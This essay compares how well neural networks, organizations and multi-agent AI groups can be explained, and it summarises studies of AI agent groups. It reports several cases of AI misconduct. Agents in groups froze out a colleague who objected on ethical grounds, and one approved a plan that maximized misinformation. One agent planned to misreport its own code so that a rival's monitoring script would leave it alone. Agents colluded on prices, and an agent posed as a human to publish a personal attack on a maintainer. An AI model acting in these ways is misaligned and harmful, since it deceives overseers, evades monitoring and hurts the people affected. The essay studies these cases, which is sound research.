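Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that algorithms should meet a higher standard of explanation than people. Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Described in terms of beliefs, its MCAS software "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. This is true in a sense, but it omits the most important fact, that the design let one faulty sensor produce the belief. Preventing another crash requires an explanation of the design. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that a design explanation would sometimes help with people too, for instance when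 a neurological disorder makes a patient swear. But they argue that because we understand the design of most algorithms better than that of the brain, and can change it more easily, we are more responsible for what algorithms do and should demand more explanation of them.

They also argue that some networks have no beliefs that anyone could state. A network that recognizes dogs might depend on a quantity such as x₁⁷ · x₄ · ∛x₅ / x₂³, where each x is the colour of one pixel. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this quantity, so only a technical explanation is possible. Researchers have since found recognizable features in much larger networks, so the example seems a little too pessimistic, but they have also found many features they cannot label.

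MCAS is an awkward example for an argument meant to cover neural networks, because it was a conventional program whose rules people wrote. It was easy to explain, and anyone with the specification could have learned that it relied on one sensor. The company was harder to explain, since the chief engineer of the MAX program approved MCAS without knowing this.

The point about responsibility is stronger, but it applies to organizations as well as algorithms. A company can redesign its committees and reporting lines much more easily than anyone can redesign a brain. If we should demand more explanation of whatever we can redesign, we should demand more of it for organizations too.

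### Three questions in one

Some of this disagreement arises because people ask for "an explanation" when they might want to know what produced a particular output, why the system is disposed to produce outputs like it, or who is answerable. The answers favour different systems:

| Question | Neural network | Organization | Easier to answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| What produced this output? | Investigators can re-run the decision and change the evidence or the internals, though they rarely get the full mechanism | Investigators compare records and testimony, and cannot test the result directly | The network, if someone kept the files and the input |
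| Why is the system disposed to do this? | Developers can train versions that differ in one respect, but this is costly and the results can be unclear | Budgets, incentives and reporting lines often give a plausible answer that is hard to test | The organization, narrowly |
| Who is answerable? | Nobody inside it | People with names and duties, though their shares may not add up to the harm | The organization |

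For narrow questions, a single output from a neural network is easier to explain than an organization's decision. Anthropic could show that one plain line about a live host stopped Mythos 5 from continuing by its original route. But it seems likely, and can't be shown, that a similar line about airbags would have changed the General Motors committee's mind in March 2005.

In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen and colleagues trained versions of the same three models on opposite advice about fairness and cheating. They took rules of thumb from a public collection and had another AI model write a norm-breaking version of each. Models trained on the norm-breaking versions tended to justify their choices by self-interest, whereas the original models had cited safety. Instructions given at the time of use could override this disposition or produce a similar one in a model without the training.

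This is a controlled experiment on the source of a disposition. No one can run a similar experiment on NASA, because it would require two copies of the agency with different budgets. The models were fairly small, though, and the researchers knew what they had changed, whereas an investigator who finds an unwanted behavior in a large model has to search for its source. The organizational explanations are less well tested, but they are specific enough to act on. Diane Vaughan, for example, identified the causes that NASA's reforms had left in place before Columbia was lost.

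People who want to know who is answerable for what a network did have to ask about an organization. For example, staff at Anthropic decided to release the version of Mythos 5 trained without the impossible tasks, and the model's parameters contain no record of who argued for that decision.

### When the staff are AI agents

Developers can build an organization out of neural networks by giving several copies of a model different jobs and letting them work together. The group divides labour as a company does, but researchers can copy and re-run every member.

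Researchers, mostly at Anthropic, built such groups for *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). In one setting, agents in a consultancy emailed each other and wrote a proposal for a client. The clients' requests came from real enforcement cases, such as one against a bank that had increased its profits through discriminatory lending. For comparison, a single agent received the same request and a list of the roles, and simulated the discussion by itself.

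With Claude Opus 4.1, the groups' proposals served the client's business goals better than single agents' proposals but were less ethical, judged by Anthropic's published principles for Claude. The average gap in ethics was 2.92 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, which raised their ethics scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points without refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals also found the groups' work less ethical.

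The transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their part without considering them. When an agent objected, the others ignored its e-mails and then stopped writing to it. In a software team building a news recommender, one agent wrote a fairly balanced ranking method but then approved a colleague's plan that maximized misinformation, without mentioning the conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a similar case in a real swarm of agents, where there is no evidence so far that any of them tried to report or stop what the swarm was doing.

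Anthropic's mistaken first account of the Mythos 5 incidents also came from reading transcripts. Shen and colleagues have stronger evidence because a transcript reliably records who stopped writing to whom, even if it doesn't reveal what a model believed. But the transcript cannot show that the proposal would have been better if the others had kept listening. Researchers could test this by running the group again with the objector's e-mails delivered.

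They did test the effect of structure by building 90 different consultancies, with 3 to 16 agents and various hierarchies and lines of communication. No one could vary the structure of General Motors in this way. The gap did not depend strongly on size, hierarchy or communication. This makes it less clear how much of the gap is due to the division of labour, since all 90 groups divided the work in some way.

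Not all such groups behave worse than their members. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap in the consultancy fell from 0.483 to 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it did not shrink for the news recommender. With two OpenAI models, the researchers found differences in only some scenarios.

*Artificial Organisations* (2026) proposes deliberately dividing information among agents. Those that check work would see different information from those that produce it, and the software would enforce the separation. Structural secrecy would remain, but there would at least be an exact list of what each agent could not see, whereas Valukas had to work that out from hundreds of interviews.

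### Would complete transcripts be enough?

A complete record of every message, instruction and reasoning text from every agent in such a group would sometimes be enough to explain its decision. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, for instance in hiring. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of other models 17 to 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

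If the decisive fact never came up, a transcript of the discussion would not explain the mistake. But an investigator who also had each agent's instructions could see which agents had the fact and did not mention it, and could piece together the full explanation from the four files. At General Motors, by contrast, nobody had a list of what each engineer knew when the meeting began.

Complete transcripts can also expose false records. Anthropic gave three agents contradictory orders to rewrite the same program in different languages, and they began sabotaging each other. One agent's reasoning text showed that it planned to make its version report that it was written in a rival's language, so that the rival's monitoring script would leave it alone. Someone who had only the server's status reports would have been misled, much as the unchanged part number misled General Motors' investigators.

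Some behaviour can't be traced to any sentence in the transcripts. In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same. When they could message each other privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. An investigator would find no agreement in those transcripts, because the agents never made one in words.

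The prices may have matched because copies of the same model tend to do the same thing in the same situation. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Each agent's transcript would show an unremarkable choice, and only their shared parameters explain the coincidence. The matching prices may have a simpler cause, since any seller can profit from following a competitor's visible price. Running the game with a mix of models would help distinguish these explanations.

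The amount of material is also a problem. When agents competed for a system with limited capacity, one run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. Nobody will read a record of that size without help from other AI models, and the monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning shows that such help can fail badly. Complete transcripts would therefore be enough to explain the decisions of some groups, but for others an investigator would still need to run experiments on the whole group and on the underlying model.

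Even when a group's behavior is fully explained, there may be nobody to answer for it. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 conditions that can leave no one able to justify an outcome and face the consequences. The paper applies the list to OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of a widely used programming library after the agent's proposed code change was rejected. The agent posed as a human specialist, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it.

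Nguyen and colleagues detected 17 of the 20 conditions. The number is high partly because several of the conditions hold for any current AI system, such as being unable to be a legal person or to learn from punishment. They also relied on three public sources about a single, unusually autonomous system. But some details are specific to this case, such as the software licence that disclaims liability and the agent's ability to edit the file that described its own character. Outsiders could not reconstruct why the agent wrote the attack. In principle someone could have copied and re-run it, but only its unknown operator was in a position to do so.

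Agents that create other agents make this worse, because the chain can grow faster than anyone can trace it. Nguyen and colleagues think that existing measures can close some of these gaps, for example by making one person in a company clearly responsible. Closing others would require new liability rules, which companies that benefit from the present ones may resist. No rule can make a program feel remorse, so for that gap the law can only make a person liable regardless of fault or restrict where such agents may operate. The operator's name would have been more useful to the volunteer than a complete transcript.
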